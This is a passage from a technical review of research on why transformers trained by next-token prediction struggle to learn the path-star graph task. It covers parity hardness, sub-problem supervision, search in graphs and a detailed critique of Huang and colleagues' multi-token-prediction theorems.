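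Their experiments show a larger gap in practice. They used 64-bit inputs, a hidden subset of 32 bits and 100,000 examples. A model trained on the answer alone stopped improving almost immediately, even with several layers. A second model, trained with teacher forcing on all 31 results, solved the task. A third was scored on every result but had to build on its own earlier outputs. It never learned the answer because its early mistakes spoiled the later steps. A fourth also built on its own outputs, but solved the task with a filter that set later steps to zero until the earlier ones carried usable information. Teacher forcing, which Bachmann and Nagarajan blame for the path-star failure, was one of two methods that made this version of parity learnable.

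### The globality barrier

The gradient bounds concern a target drawn from a large collection, but finding a path is one fixed task. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of difficulty for single tasks, called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that together give usable information about the answer, when the learner also knows how often each token occurs. "Usable" means that the information shrinks no faster than polynomially as the input gets longer.

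Abbe and colleagues' main example is a graph of $2n$ nodes, which form either one ring or two separate rings of $n$. The model must say whether two marked nodes are connected. Any $n-1$ edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least $n$. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on batches of 512 fresh graphs. The number of updates needed rose steeply with $n$ for all three model sizes, and the smallest model, with 10 million parameters, failed to learn the task within 100,000 updates when $n \ge 7$.

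"How Far Can Transformers Reason?" conjectures that a transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. It proves only that learning fails when the degree grows, and only for one variant of the ring task. In that variant, three tracks run through $n$ levels and then return to the start, forming a single ring with probability 2/3 and three separate rings otherwise. The theorem shows that a transformer of polynomial size with random initial weights, trained by gradient descent on the average loss over all possible inputs, never does meaningfully better than always guessing a single ring.

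In the variant, each level rearranges three tracks, and the answer depends on the combined effect of all the rearrangements. If one rearrangement is hidden, the probability of a single ring remains exactly 2/3, even if the model has followed all the others correctly. Abbe and colleagues also identify a symmetry as essential to the barrier. At random initialization, the network treats all input positions alike, so it has no built-in tendency to pick out the right combination of edges. They note that a causal mask, or position codes that mark the relevant tokens, could make some global tasks easier.

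An extension of the theorem covers models that may write extra tokens in a scratchpad before answering but receive no training signal on what to write. The barrier remains, so extra room for computation isn't enough. In the paper's experiments, training models on what to write in the scratchpad could overcome the barrier, provided that each written step depended on only a few tokens.

### Parity inside a star graph

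*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) connects these results to the first node by encoding parity in a star graph with two arms. The start is node 0, which has edges to nodes 1 and −1. Each later level has a positive and a negative node, and one input bit determines how they connect to the next level. The arms cross if the bit is 1 and stay on their own sides if it is 0. The goal is the positive node at the last level.

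Take the bits 1, 0, 1. The arms are then

0 → 1 → −2 → −3 → 4
0 → −1 → 2 → 3 → −4

The goal is 4, so the first node is 1. Changing the last bit to 0 removes one crossing, so the arm that reaches 4 now begins with −1. The first node is 1 when the number of 1s in the string is even and −1 when it is odd, so a model that can choose the first node in every such graph can compute parity. Hu and colleagues conclude that, once a model has perfected the shortcut, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning the parity of a full string of bits.

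The construction is sound, but it does not prove that training must fail on ordinary path-star graphs. It numbers the nodes so that each number reveals the node's level, whereas the experiments number them at random. It also encodes full parity, which depends on every bit, so there is no hidden subset. The variance theorem averages over possible hidden subsets, so it does not apply here, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn full parity.

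Most hardness results show that some function in a class is hard to learn, but leave open whether a particular function is. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* discusses this gap and adds that two more recent papers prove full parity itself hard for gradient descent, which strengthens Hu and colleagues' argument. Contrived starting conditions can still make a single fixed function learnable.

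The number of hidden steps does not by itself determine how hard the task is to learn. Frydenlund considers it an open question why the first node is hard to learn from a single target. Frydenlund had conjectured that the difficulty comes from the answer's sensitivity to one input token, the goal, but the 2025 experiments gave this little support. In one of those experiments, each arm's edges appeared in order, interleaved with those of the other arms, and models could learn the task with ordinary next-token training even though the arms were as long as before. When the edges are fully shuffled, an edge may come before or after the one that continues it, and a model that can only look at earlier positions has to learn a separate way of passing information for each case. Models have also learned chains of up to ten steps from the first node alone when the graph was stored in their weights.

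### Why the order of the written steps matters

The path-star answer contains the intermediate results, which are the later nodes of the arm, but they come after the choice that depends on them. If the training text for the earlier arm 4 → 8 → 2 → 7 gives the backward trace 7, 2, 8 before the answer, the model copies the goal, looks up what precedes 7, and then looks up what precedes 2. Each lookup has its own target and starts from a token already in the input. When the model begins the answer, it can copy the 8 from the trace.

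If the answer comes first, as in 4, 8, 2, 7, the model must produce 8 before it has written the 2 that leads to it, and it can then use the shortcut to predict the 2. The model trains on single lookups in both formats, but those lookups compute the first node only when the trace comes before the answer. During generation, a model that has already written the trace can also use it as input for the answer.

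The positive theorems are compatible with the path-star failure because Wies and colleagues and Kim and Suzuki place the intermediate results before the answer. In the path-star task, the rest of the arm comes after the first node, and Bachmann and Nagarajan describe it as a chain of thought supplied in hindsight. With teacherless training, however, some models did learn the first node from targets that came after it, and Bachmann and Nagarajan note that the existing theorems on intermediate supervision do not fully explain this success.

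## The view that the training data lack easier sub-problems

Frydenlund attributes the successes of teacherless training to the shorter first-node problems it creates, not to the loss of the shortcut. If so, ordinary next-token training should also succeed when the examples include such problems, even with the shortcut in place. Frydenlund's 2025 experiments tested this prediction.

### Supervision adulteration

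Researchers usually use "supervision" to mean the target labels. Frydenlund also counts the inputs, because the task designer chooses them too and they determine what the model must compute to predict each target. In the arm s → a → b → c → g, revealing a lets the model predict b with one lookup forwards from a instead of two lookups back from the goal g, so the same target trains a different skill. Frydenlund calls this supervision adulteration, which happens when extra information in the input makes a target too easy to teach the intended computation.

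Searching backward for a includes the shorter searches for c and b. Sub-problem decomposition means that the model gets training signal from these shorter searches. When all arms have the same length and teacher forcing reveals each node's predecessor, no target in the training data requires only part of the backward search, because predicting the first node requires all of it and predicting the later nodes requires none.

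Frydenlund trained small eight-layer decoder-only transformers on 100 million freshly generated graphs, usually with five runs for each graph shape. A run counted as a success if the model wrote more than 95% of arms correctly. Ordinary next-token training failed in all 40 runs, which covered graphs with two to five arms, each with four or six nodes after the start.

### Five ways of supplying shorter searches

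One change hides some of the revealed nodes during training, replacing them with blanks or with other nodes from the graph. If a is hidden, the model can no longer find b with one forward lookup, but it can work back from g in two. Replacing a with a wrong node instead of a blank also teaches the model that the forward lookup is unreliable. The loss is still the next-token loss, and adding this kind of noise to the input is a standard technique. However, some of the sub-problems this creates may not help the model learn to search backwards. When a is visible and b is hidden, for example, the model can reach c by following two edges forwards from a.

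Ranking-into-the-future adds a second loss. At each answer position $i$, the model gives a score $\sigma_i[j]$ to the arm's $j$-th node, and the nodes still to come must score in the order in which they will appear:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i}\sum_{k > j} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (\sigma_i[j] - \sigma_i[k])\bigr).$$

A pair of nodes adds nothing to the loss once the nearer one scores at least 1 higher than the farther one. A similar term requires every node on the arm to score above every node off it. Before writing a, the model must therefore rank a, b, c and g in that order using only the question. Placing c takes one backward lookup, and placing b takes two. Of the five changes, only this one goes beyond next-token prediction, as Frydenlund acknowledges. The order matters when there are many arms. A simpler version, which predicts the remaining nodes as an unordered set, succeeded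 in 28 of 30 runs with two or three arms of up to eight nodes after the start, but in only 3 of 30 with four or five arms.

Another change replaces the arms with lopsided trees. Suppose a leads to b and d, b is a dead end, and d leads to the goal, g. The answer lists the dead-end branch first so that the goal still comes last, which gives s, a, b, d, g. To write b after a, the model must work out which of b and d leads to the goal and then write the other one. This is the same kind of problem as choosing the first node, but with a shorter search. The local shortcut also fails at the next step, because no edge joins b to d. Nine tenths of the training graphs were trees and the rest were path-star graphs. The tests used only path-star graphs.

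The other two changes alter the questions used in training. In one, the question contains a random node on the arm instead of its last node. Finding a takes one lookup if that node is b and two if it is c. In the other, the training graphs have arms of different lengths. Both changes leave the shortcut fully available, because the model is still given the correct preceding node whenever it predicts a later one.

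The table gives the percentage of successful runs. Each column heading gives the number of arms and the number of nodes after the start, and a dash means Frydenlund reported no runs.

| Training | Shortcut available? | 2 × 4 | 5 × 4 | 2 × 6 | 5 × 6 | 2 × 8 | 5 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Runs of nodes blanked | Partly | 100 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
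| Ranking future nodes | Yes, for the next node | 100 | 80 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Lopsided trees | Partly | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| Question names any node | Yes | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 | – | – |
| Lengths mixed, up to the one shown | Yes | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Models trained on graphs of mixed lengths were also tested on mixed lengths, which makes a high average easier to reach. The 95% threshold still rules out a model that solves only the shorter arms. With two arms and up to eight nodes after the start, a model that guessed on the longest arms and solved the rest would score about 94%.

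Varying the number of arms while keeping their length fixed did not help in any of 15 runs. This fits Frydenlund's account, because the backward search is just as long in a graph with fewer arms.

Models have succeeded with the shortcut fully available, so the shortcut alone doesn't prevent learning. These successes are compatible with Bachmann and Nagarajan's narrower claim that the shortcut stops the later nodes from helping the model learn the first node, since in these cases the help comes from other examples. Learning from other examples is less efficient, because a graph with a shorter arm supplies one useful target, while an answer with hidden nodes or a tree can supply several. Frydenlund suggests that this may explain the weaker results on longer arms.

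These experiments are sensitive to details that have little to do with planning. Hu and colleagues had also tried questions that name any node on the arm, to test whether sub-problems would help, and reported failure. Frydenlund repeated the experiment under the original conditions, with a fixed set of training graphs, 100 possible node numbers and the question after the graph. 3 of 20 runs succeeded, compared with 16 of 20 under the new conditions. A study with one run per setting could easily have missed the effect.

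### Where these methods fail

None of the methods keeps working as the graphs grow. Ranking-into-the-future did best. In every run, it solved graphs with two arms of 11 nodes each, not counting the start node. With five arms of that length, every run beat chance by more than ten percentage points, but none reached 95%. Frydenlund thinks such runs would have succeeded with more training, so this limit may partly reflect how long the models were trained. With the other methods, many runs on the larger graphs never got clearly above chance.

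Frydenlund also tried scratchpads, in which the model writes intermediate text before the answer. In one version, the model listed the nodes of the correct arm in any order. Neighbours in the list are often not neighbours on the arm, so predicting the list requires lookups across several edges. This worked in every run with four nodes after the start, but in none with four or five arms of eight nodes. The data allowed the model to list the nodes backwards from the goal, which would have made each step a single lookup, but it did not learn to do this.

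The most informative failure came with a different scratchpad, in which the model had to pair the first node of every arm with that arm's last node and sort the pairs by the number of either the first or the last node. Only 4 of 80 runs succeeded, all with two arms. The models learned to list the first nodes, which are the neighbours of the start, and the last nodes, which appear in only one edge, but could not match them. With four arms, they chose the correct partner 1/4 of the time for the first pair, 1/3 for the second and 1/2 for the third, as expected from guessing among the remaining nodes.

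In half of these experiments, the scratchpad already showed one end of an arm when the model had to name the other, so the model only had to follow an arm, not choose one. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty lies in reconstructing an arm from shuffled edges, and that the path-star task is a poor test of planning. The first conclusion is well supported. The second depends on what counts as planning, because a model that can't follow a chain internally also can't work out where each possible first step leads.

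### What the causal mask adds

The causal mask, which hides later positions, makes shuffled edges harder to join. Suppose the model needs to join 3 → 6 to 6 → 0. If 3 → 6 comes later in the input, the model can attend back from its position to 6 → 0 and record that node 6 leads to 0. If 3 → 6 comes first, the model must attend back from the position of 6 → 0 and record that node 6 comes from 3. The model needs both rules for an arm whose edges appear in mixed order.

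Frydenlund removed the need for two rules by keeping each arm's edges in order while interleaving them with the other arms' edges. Ordinary next-token training then solved two arms of four or six nodes after the start in every run, and two arms of eight nodes in 2 of 5 runs. It still failed on five arms of six nodes. Combining this order with blanked nodes solved five arms of eight nodes in 3 of 5 runs, while blanking alone had never solved that size. The mask and the missing sub-problems therefore seem to be separate obstacles.

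The ordered layout may also help in a way that Frydenlund does not discuss. Frydenlund built it by repeatedly picking an arm and adding its next edge. If each pick is random and there are two arms of four edges, the arm that starts first also finishes first in about 66% of graphs. A model could therefore beat chance by comparing positions, without following any edges, and this partial success could give gradient descent a signal that is missing when the edges are fully shuffled.

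Earlier experiments also suggest that the causal mask contributes to the failure. In 2024, Frydenlund kept each arm's edges together and shuffled only the arms. When the question came after the graph, all 11 runs succeeded with two arms, but only 1 of 11 succeeded with four or five. When the question came first, every run succeeded. A model can solve this layout by looking back a fixed distance from the goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about search. But it shows that a decoder-only model benefits when the goal comes before the edges.

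With fully shuffled edges, Frydenlund had the most success with an encoder-only transformer, in which every position can draw on every other. Each batch included the same graph with different goals, which discouraged the model from linking the answer to irrelevant nodes. The larger version succeeded in 91% to 100% of runs for two to five arms. But its training also hid random parts of the answer, which supplies sub-problems. A model with separate encoders for the question and the answer did much worse despite having the same kind of training and no causal mask, so removing the mask is not enough by itself. Frydenlund could not fully explain the difference between the two models.

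### Training on searches of every length

Work on more general graphs supports the idea that examples should range from easy to hard. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a directed graph without cycles, a start and a goal, and trained them to output the next node on a path between the two. Each example had only one target node, so there was no revealed answer and no local shortcut. The transformers also had no causal mask.

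Saparov and colleagues measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps a model must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Simple random graphs usually have a lookahead of one or two, and a model trained on them did badly on longer searches because it had seen so few. The team therefore designed a balanced distribution, in which every lookahead up to a maximum was equally common and simple rules of thumb did not help. A six-layer model trained on 883 million such examples, with up to 41 nodes each, solved new graphs almost perfectly. A model trained on lookaheads up to 12 also solved graphs with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

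They also trained a model on star graphs with varying numbers of arms and varying arm lengths. It did reasonably well on the balanced graphs, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan's models, trained on star graphs of one fixed length, had failed. Frydenlund attributes the difference to the mixture of lengths, which supplies the easier sub-problems. The model also had no causal mask and many more training examples, which may have contributed.

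To find out how the models solved the task, Saparov and colleagues altered attention weights and input tokens one at a time and recorded which changes affected the result. They used this to reconstruct the computation for 2,000 test graphs. In nearly all of them, the trained models appeared to search from every node in parallel. Each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges sets that overlap. On the arm s → a → b → c → g, the position for s might first store a, while the position for a stores b. The next layer merges these, so the position for s now includes b. By then the position for b includes g, so another merge connects s to g. The reach can double with each layer, from one step to two to four, so a few layers can cover a long path. The models often merged smaller sets than they could have, which may be why they did not generalize much beyond the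 lookaheads in their training data.

Even with balanced data, models were less likely to learn the task as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 copies of an eight-layer model for each maximum graph size, on 236 million examples each, and the share that succeeded fell almost to zero for the largest graphs. They then varied the number of parameters on graphs of up to 31 nodes. Larger models reached an early plateau sooner, but model size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to get past it. Decoder-only models with a more modern position encoding showed the same pattern.

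Writing out the search did not remove the problem. Saparov and colleagues trained models to predict each move of a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then backs up. A three-layer model could learn this at every graph size they tried, but learning became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but more total computation.

### Which graphs transformers learn to connect

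Easy examples may also matter because examples beyond a model's reach can teach it the wrong rule. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a simplified transformer that must determine which nodes of a graph are connected. They proved that $L$ layers can handle every graph in which the shortest path between any two connected nodes has at most $3^L$ steps, and that no choice of nonnegative weights handles every graph beyond that limit. The reach triples at each layer. If every node already holds a list of the nodes within $r$ steps, two nodes up to $2r$ apart have overlapping lists, so attention can match them. Copying the other node's list then extends the reach by another $r$, to $3r$.

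Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on random graphs of 20 nodes. It was almost perfect on new random graphs, but got nearly every graph wrong when the nodes formed two separate chains of ten. The longest path in such a chain has nine steps, which is the theoretical limit for two layers. They trace the failure to training graphs with paths beyond the limit. The model can't verify those connections step by step, but it can lower its loss by guessing that two nodes with many edges are connected. Their analysis shows that graphs beyond the limit strengthen this guess, while graphs within it strengthen the step-by-step method. When the training data contained only graphs within the limit, both the simplified and the standard transformer learned the correct method.

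This limit can't directly explain the path-star failure, since eight-layer models failed on arms that were well within what they could represent. In both cases, though, a model learns whatever lowers its loss soonest, and the mix of training examples affects whether that is a search or a rule of thumb.

The shape of the graph also affects how well transformers learn which nodes are connected. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained four-layer transformers on pairs of nodes from a single large graph, labelled by whether a path led from one to the other. The graph never appeared in the input. The models learned low-dimensional grids well, and larger models did better. They struggled when the graph consisted of many separate chains. Adding parameters helped much less on these graphs, although longer chains did help.

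On a grid, a model can solve the task without searching. If every edge points right or up, one node can reach another exactly when the second is neither to the left of the first nor below it, so the model only has to learn two coordinates for each node. Separate chains can't be mapped this simply. Removing the start node from a path-star graph leaves a set of separate chains, which may be partly why the task is hard. But the comparison is loose, because a model working on path-star graphs has to read a new graph from each input.

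### Is needing such help itself the defect?

A defender of Bachmann and Nagarajan can accept all these results and reply that a good training method shouldn't need the data rearranged. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* treats the task as a minimal adversarial example for next-token training because its solution is so simple. Anyone who has to rearrange the data to make the method work must already know what the sub-problems are.

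Blanking out nodes gives this reply its best support, because it uses the same kind of graphs and answers as ordinary training and only stops teacher forcing from wasting them. The experiments with mixed lengths favour Frydenlund, because they keep both teacher forcing and the next-token loss and change only the data. They refute the claim that next-token training can't teach the task, but not Nagarajan's weaker claim that many correct demonstrations do not guarantee success.

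For ordinary text, the risk depends on how often a skill appears only in its hardest form. Frydenlund expects the failure to be rare or mild there, but Saparov and colleagues found that even an ideal range of difficulty can be insufficient for larger problems.

Frydenlund also claims that decomposing the task into sub-problems is necessary for learning it, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that decomposition helps. Models learned short arms of a single length when each arm's edges appeared in order, although Frydenlund identifies no sub-problems in that setting. In the 2024 experiments, a model with an unmasked encoder for the question learned fully shuffled graphs with three arms in up to 5 of 11 runs. Those runs used ordinary teacher forcing and arms of one length.

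The first-node experiments by Xu and colleagues test the claim more directly, because each model trained on arms of only one length. The small transformer still learned arms with three nodes after the start, and fine-tuned versions of the large language models GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned arms with five, but all of them failed at six. So models can learn a short search without easier examples, but the limit is low and rises only slightly with scale.

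Xu and colleagues also found that shorter problems help beyond that limit. Large models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight nodes never beat chance, but the best models trained only on shorter arms did so at those lengths, because a longer arm needs only more repetitions of the same step. In another experiment, they taught the small transformer to write out the backward trace and then gradually removed the written steps. It could then solve two arms of six nodes internally, twice the length it could learn from the first node alone.

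Frydenlund acknowledges that the experiments do not explain why models need the sub-problems. Frydenlund also leaves open whether the learned shortcut interferes with learning the search or is only a harmless symptom of some other problem.

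## The view that next-token gradients push early layers away from the goal

Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to how a transformer's layers have to learn together. In their account, the model can choose the first node only if an early layer looks up the goal and a later layer then works backwards from it. They argue that next-token loss trains the early layer to attend elsewhere, while an extra prediction target, such as the token after next, directly trains it to attend to the goal. They support this with theorems about a very small transformer and experiments on several planning tasks. The experiments are more convincing than the theorem about next-token loss, whose proof leaves out half of that loss.

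### A graph that branches at every step

If the local shortcut were the whole problem, extra targets should help only on tasks where the shortcut works. Huang and colleagues tested this on two kinds of graph. The first was a path-star graph with two arms, each with four nodes after the start. A transformer with 16 million parameters, trained only to predict the next token, stayed at chance accuracy (50%) however many examples it trained on. When the network also had to predict the token after next, it reached 100% with 500,000 examples. At test time, both models wrote the path one token at a time, without using the extra output.

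The second kind was the binary tree. Its branches disable the shortcut, and next-token training on it improves with scale. Next-token training still did worse than multi-token prediction in most settings, especially when data or parameters were scarce. Huang and colleagues conclude that extra targets do more than disable the shortcut.

That conclusion is reasonable, though they raise one caution themselves. A tree of fixed shape allows only a finite number of different problems, so a large model with around 500,000 examples might memorize them all. High scores at that scale are therefore weak evidence of planning. The comparison is more informative with less data or a smaller model, which is also where the extra targets helped most.

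However, the tree experiment doesn't show what the additional benefit is. At the start of the path, the extra target is closer to the goal than the next node is, so finding it takes a shorter backward search. Extra targets would therefore also help on the tree if Frydenlund is right that models fail because they lack easier sub-problems.

### Countdown and 3-SAT

Huang and colleagues also tried two tasks without graphs. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 by computing (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). In 3-SAT, the model receives a logical formula and must set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. The formulas had 45 clauses and seven variables, so each had 128 possible assignments.

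The Countdown model had 85 million parameters and trained on a million puzzles. The 3-SAT model had 5.3 million parameters and trained on 50,000 formulas. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with ordinary next-token training in the first row.

| Tokens predicted at each position | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
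| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

The gain is very large on 3-SAT but under five points on Countdown. Predicting four tokens did worse than predicting three on both tasks, so adding targets does not always help.

These tasks show that the benefit extends beyond path-finding, but they can't separate the rival explanations as the tree does, because teacher forcing still makes their later tokens easier. Once a model has 97 − 40 = 57 and 14 − 11 = 3, only one division remains. Once it has the values of six variables, it can find the seventh by checking the clauses. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) used Countdown and satisfiability problems to argue for training with discrete diffusion instead, and attributed diffusion's advantage to an imbalance between a task's subgoals.

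### A transformer reduced to two lookups

Huang and colleagues use the smallest path-star graph for their theory, with two arms of two nodes each after the start. The input in the running example has ten tokens. The goal is 0, so the model has to write 6, the first node on the path to 0, and then 0.

Their transformer consists only of two attention layers. It is "disentangled", meaning it stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to the earlier ones, as a standard transformer does. It can only copy numbers from the input, so its predictions depend entirely on which positions it attends to.

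Let $Z$ be the list of input tokens, with one row for each position. Let $A$ be the table of layer 1's attention weights, in which row $r$ shows how position $r$ divides its attention among positions 1 to $r$. Let $b$ be the row of weights with which the last position attends in layer 2. The model's two predictions are

$$p_{\text{next}} = b\,A\,Z, \qquad p_{\text{extra}} = A_{10}\,Z,$$

where $A_{10}$ is the last row of $A$. Multiplying by $Z$ adds up the weight on each number. If 30% of the weight falls on positions that hold a 6, then 6 gets probability 0.3. The extra prediction uses layer 1 alone, while the next-token prediction uses layer 2 to combine what layer 1 has fetched.

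In the theorems about learning, layer 1 attends by distance only. A learned number $w(k)$ scores the token $k$ places back, and it is the same for every position:

$$A_{r,j} = \frac{e^{w(r-j)}}{\sum_{i \le r} e^{w(r-i)}}.$$

Layer 2 can use both content and position. Its weights are

$$b = \text{softmax}\bigl(A_{10}\,(Z C Z^\top + P)\bigr),$$

where the matrix $C$ scores matches between numbers and $P$ scores positions. The term $A_{10}$ at the front means that layer 2 searches for whatever layer 1 fetched at the last position.

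The training loss has three parts:

$$L = \tfrac14\,\ell_{\text{first}} + \tfrac14\,\ell_{\text{last}} + \tfrac12\,\ell_{\text{extra}}.$$

The first two are the next-token losses on 6 and 0. The third is the loss on the extra target, also 0, which the model predicts before it has written the 6.

### The backward circuit

The model can find the first node if layer 1 makes every position read the token just before it. In the running example, layer 1 then fetches the following:

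| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Fetched by layer 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Position 10 now holds the goal, 0, because the question lists the goal just before the start. Layer 2 matches this 0 to the one at position 4, in the edge 6→0. Layer 1 has already stored the preceding 6 there, so layer 2 returns 6.

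The question also contains a 0, at position 9, which layer 2 has to ignore. A negative score in $P$ ensures that it does. In this example, the wrong match would also return 6, because the last edge in the list ends in 6. With another edge order, it would usually return a wrong node.

Huang and colleagues give explicit weights for this circuit. They set the scores for the preceding token in layer 1 and for matching numbers in layer 2 to a large number $\gamma$, and the score for position 9 to $-\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ concentrates the attention more sharply on the intended positions.

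Their Theorem 1 states that the circuit is a stationary point, a setting at which the gradient is zero. The reason lies in the softmax function. If $s_i$ is the attention weight on position $i$ and $a_j$ is the score of position $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial a_j} = s_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - s_j).$$

When one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, all these slopes are zero, and so are the gradients that pass through them. Training that reached the circuit could therefore stay there, but this doesn't show that training would reach it.

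The circuit also gets the token after 6 wrong. Once the model writes 6, the analysis puts it in position 10, replacing the 3. The next token should be 0. But layer 1 attends by distance alone, so it still fetches the 0 at position 9, and layer 2 finds the same edge and returns 6 again. The circuit would therefore write 3, 6, 6 instead of 3, 6, 0.

Huang and colleagues state this error in their Corollary 2, where $\ell_{\text{last}}$ is $\gamma$ plus a bounded amount. But their Corollary 1 makes the total loss proportional to $e^{-\gamma}$, which is tiny for large $\gamma$. These results conflict because $\ell_{\text{last}}$ makes up a quarter of the total. With $\gamma = 10$, $\ell_{\text{last}}$ is about 8.9 and the total is about 2.2. The proof of Corollary 1 bounds only $\ell_{\text{first}}$ and $\ell_{\text{extra}}$.

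The claim in Corollary 2 that the gradient of $\ell_{\text{last}}$ is exponentially small can't be right either. A loss that grows in step with $\gamma$ has a slope of about 1 in $\gamma$. The softmax slopes shrink, but the loss is a logarithm, so its gradient divides them by the probability of the correct token, which shrinks just as fast. The full loss would therefore push $\gamma$ back down, and Theorem 1 holds only without $\ell_{\text{last}}$.

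### How the extra target trains layer 1

Theorem 2 describes how training can find the part of the circuit that chooses the first node. This training has two phases, and each trains one layer.

In the first phase, layer 1 learns from $\ell_{\text{extra}}$ alone. The extra prediction doesn't pass through layer 2, so its gradient reaches layer 1 no matter how layer 2 is set. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling. The extra prediction's target is the goal, 0, which is always at position 9, the second-to-last position.

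At the start, all the scores are zero, and the last position gives each of the ten tokens a weight of 0.1. Two of them are the goal, one in the question and one in the edge list, so the model gives the goal a probability of 0.2. Gradient descent changes the score of a position with weight $s$ at the rate

$$s\left(\frac{u}{0.2} - 1\right),$$

where $u$ is 1 if the position holds the goal and 0 otherwise. For position 9, this is $0.1 \times (5 - 1) = 0.4$. A position in the edge list holds the goal in one graph out of eight on average, so its rate is $0.1 \times (5/8 - 1) \approx -0.04$. The score for looking one place back rises and the others fall.

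The figure of one in eight is a simplification. The goal is the last node of its arm, so it appears only as the second number of an edge. It can appear at four positions, each of which holds it in a quarter of graphs and has a rate of 0.025, still far below 0.4. Using their simplified average, Huang and colleagues prove that the lead of $w(1)$ over $w(k)$ at other distances keeps growing until every position attends to its predecessor. Only the goal has to be found at the last position, but because all positions share the same $w(k)$, the predecessor lookup also applies to positions in the edge list.

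The second phase freezes layer 1 and trains layer 2 on $\ell_{\text{first}}$, the ordinary next-token loss on the first node. Layer 1 now supplies the goal as the search term, and the position that returns the first node is where the goal appears in the edge list. Training strengthens matches between equal numbers. This alone would favour both copies of the goal equally, so training also lowers the score of position 9, which holds the other copy. Layer 2 then performs the circuit's search.

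An extra target can turn one hard problem into two easy ones. If both layers start untrained, the search in layer 2 doesn't help until layer 1 supplies the goal, and supplying the goal doesn't improve next-token prediction until layer 2 can search. The extra target rewards layer 1 for looking up the goal even before layer 2 can search.

### The sign of the next-token gradient

Theorem 3 makes the stronger claim that next-token loss alone lowers $w(1)$, the score for the preceding token, and raises the scores for tokens farther back. Training would then move layer 1 away from the circuit, starting with the first update.

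In the informal argument, an untrained layer 2 gives every position the same weight, so the next-token prediction is an average of everything layer 1 fetches. The correct answer, 6, is somewhere in the edge list but never at position 9, which holds the goal. The last position can therefore improve the prediction by attending to the edge list instead of the goal.

But every position uses the same $w(1)$, so the sign depends on all ten. Let $m_r$ be the fraction of the first $r$ tokens that equal the first node. At the start, the model gives the first node the probability

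$$\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=1}^{10} m_r.$$

Raising $w(k)$ makes position $r$ look more at the token $k$ places back. This changes position $r$'s term in the sum at the rate

$$\frac{1}{r}\,(u_{r-k} - m_r),$$

where $u_{r-k}$ is 1 if that token is the first node and 0 otherwise. The change is positive when the token is the right one and negative when it isn't.

The appendix of the paper averages this over random graphs, treating the first node as equally likely to be in any of the eight places in the edge list. For positions 1 to 8, the two terms in the bracket cancel on average. Only positions 9 and 10 remain. For the preceding token, they give

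$$\frac19\left(\frac18 - \frac19\right) + \frac1{10}\left(0 - \frac1{10}\right) = \frac{1}{648} - \frac{1}{100} \approx -0.0085.$$

The zero in the second bracket is there because the token before position 10 is always the goal. For a token two to eight places back, the sum is

$$\frac19\left(\frac18 - \frac19\right) + \frac1{10}\left(\frac18 - \frac1{10}\right) = \frac{1}{648} + \frac{1}{400} \approx 0.0040.$$

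From these signs, the appendix concludes that gradient descent lowers $w(1)$ and raises the others.

The calculation assumes that the first node appears once in the edge list, but it appears twice, here in 3→6 and 6→0. This doubles both results without changing their signs.

A second simplification does change the sign. The loss is $-\log\mu$, so its slope in each graph is minus the slope of $\mu$ divided by that graph's own $\mu$. The appendix divides by a single fixed value, but $\mu$ depends on the order of the edges. It ranges from 0.11 to 0.40 across the twelve possible placements of the two edges that contain the first node. It is small when both edges come late in the list, and in those graphs raising $w(1)$ lowers the loss. Dividing the slope of $\mu$ by the correct $\mu$ in each graph before averaging gives about +0.008, so gradient descent on $\ell_{\text{first}}$ slightly raises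 $w(1)$. In the running example, the figure is +0.013.

The informal argument is correct about position 10, whose own contribution averages −0.010. Other positions outweigh it, because looking one place back improves prediction at positions just after a 6. Position 4 is one of these, and the circuit needs the same lookup there.

The proof also leaves out $\ell_{\text{last}}$, which is half of the next-token loss. Its target is the goal, which in this setup is one place before the last position, as it is for the extra target. The same calculation, which is exact, gives $\ell_{\text{last}}$ an average push on $w(1)$ of about +0.11, much larger than the contribution of $\ell_{\text{first}}$. For the model as defined, the full next-token loss initially moves layer 1 towards the preceding token, the opposite of what Theorem 3 states.

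That result depends partly on an unusual feature of the setup. In ordinary training, the 6 would follow the 3 instead of replacing it, so the goal would be two places before the last position. The loss on the last node would favour looking two places back, which doesn't help the model find the goal from position 10, where it predicts the first node.

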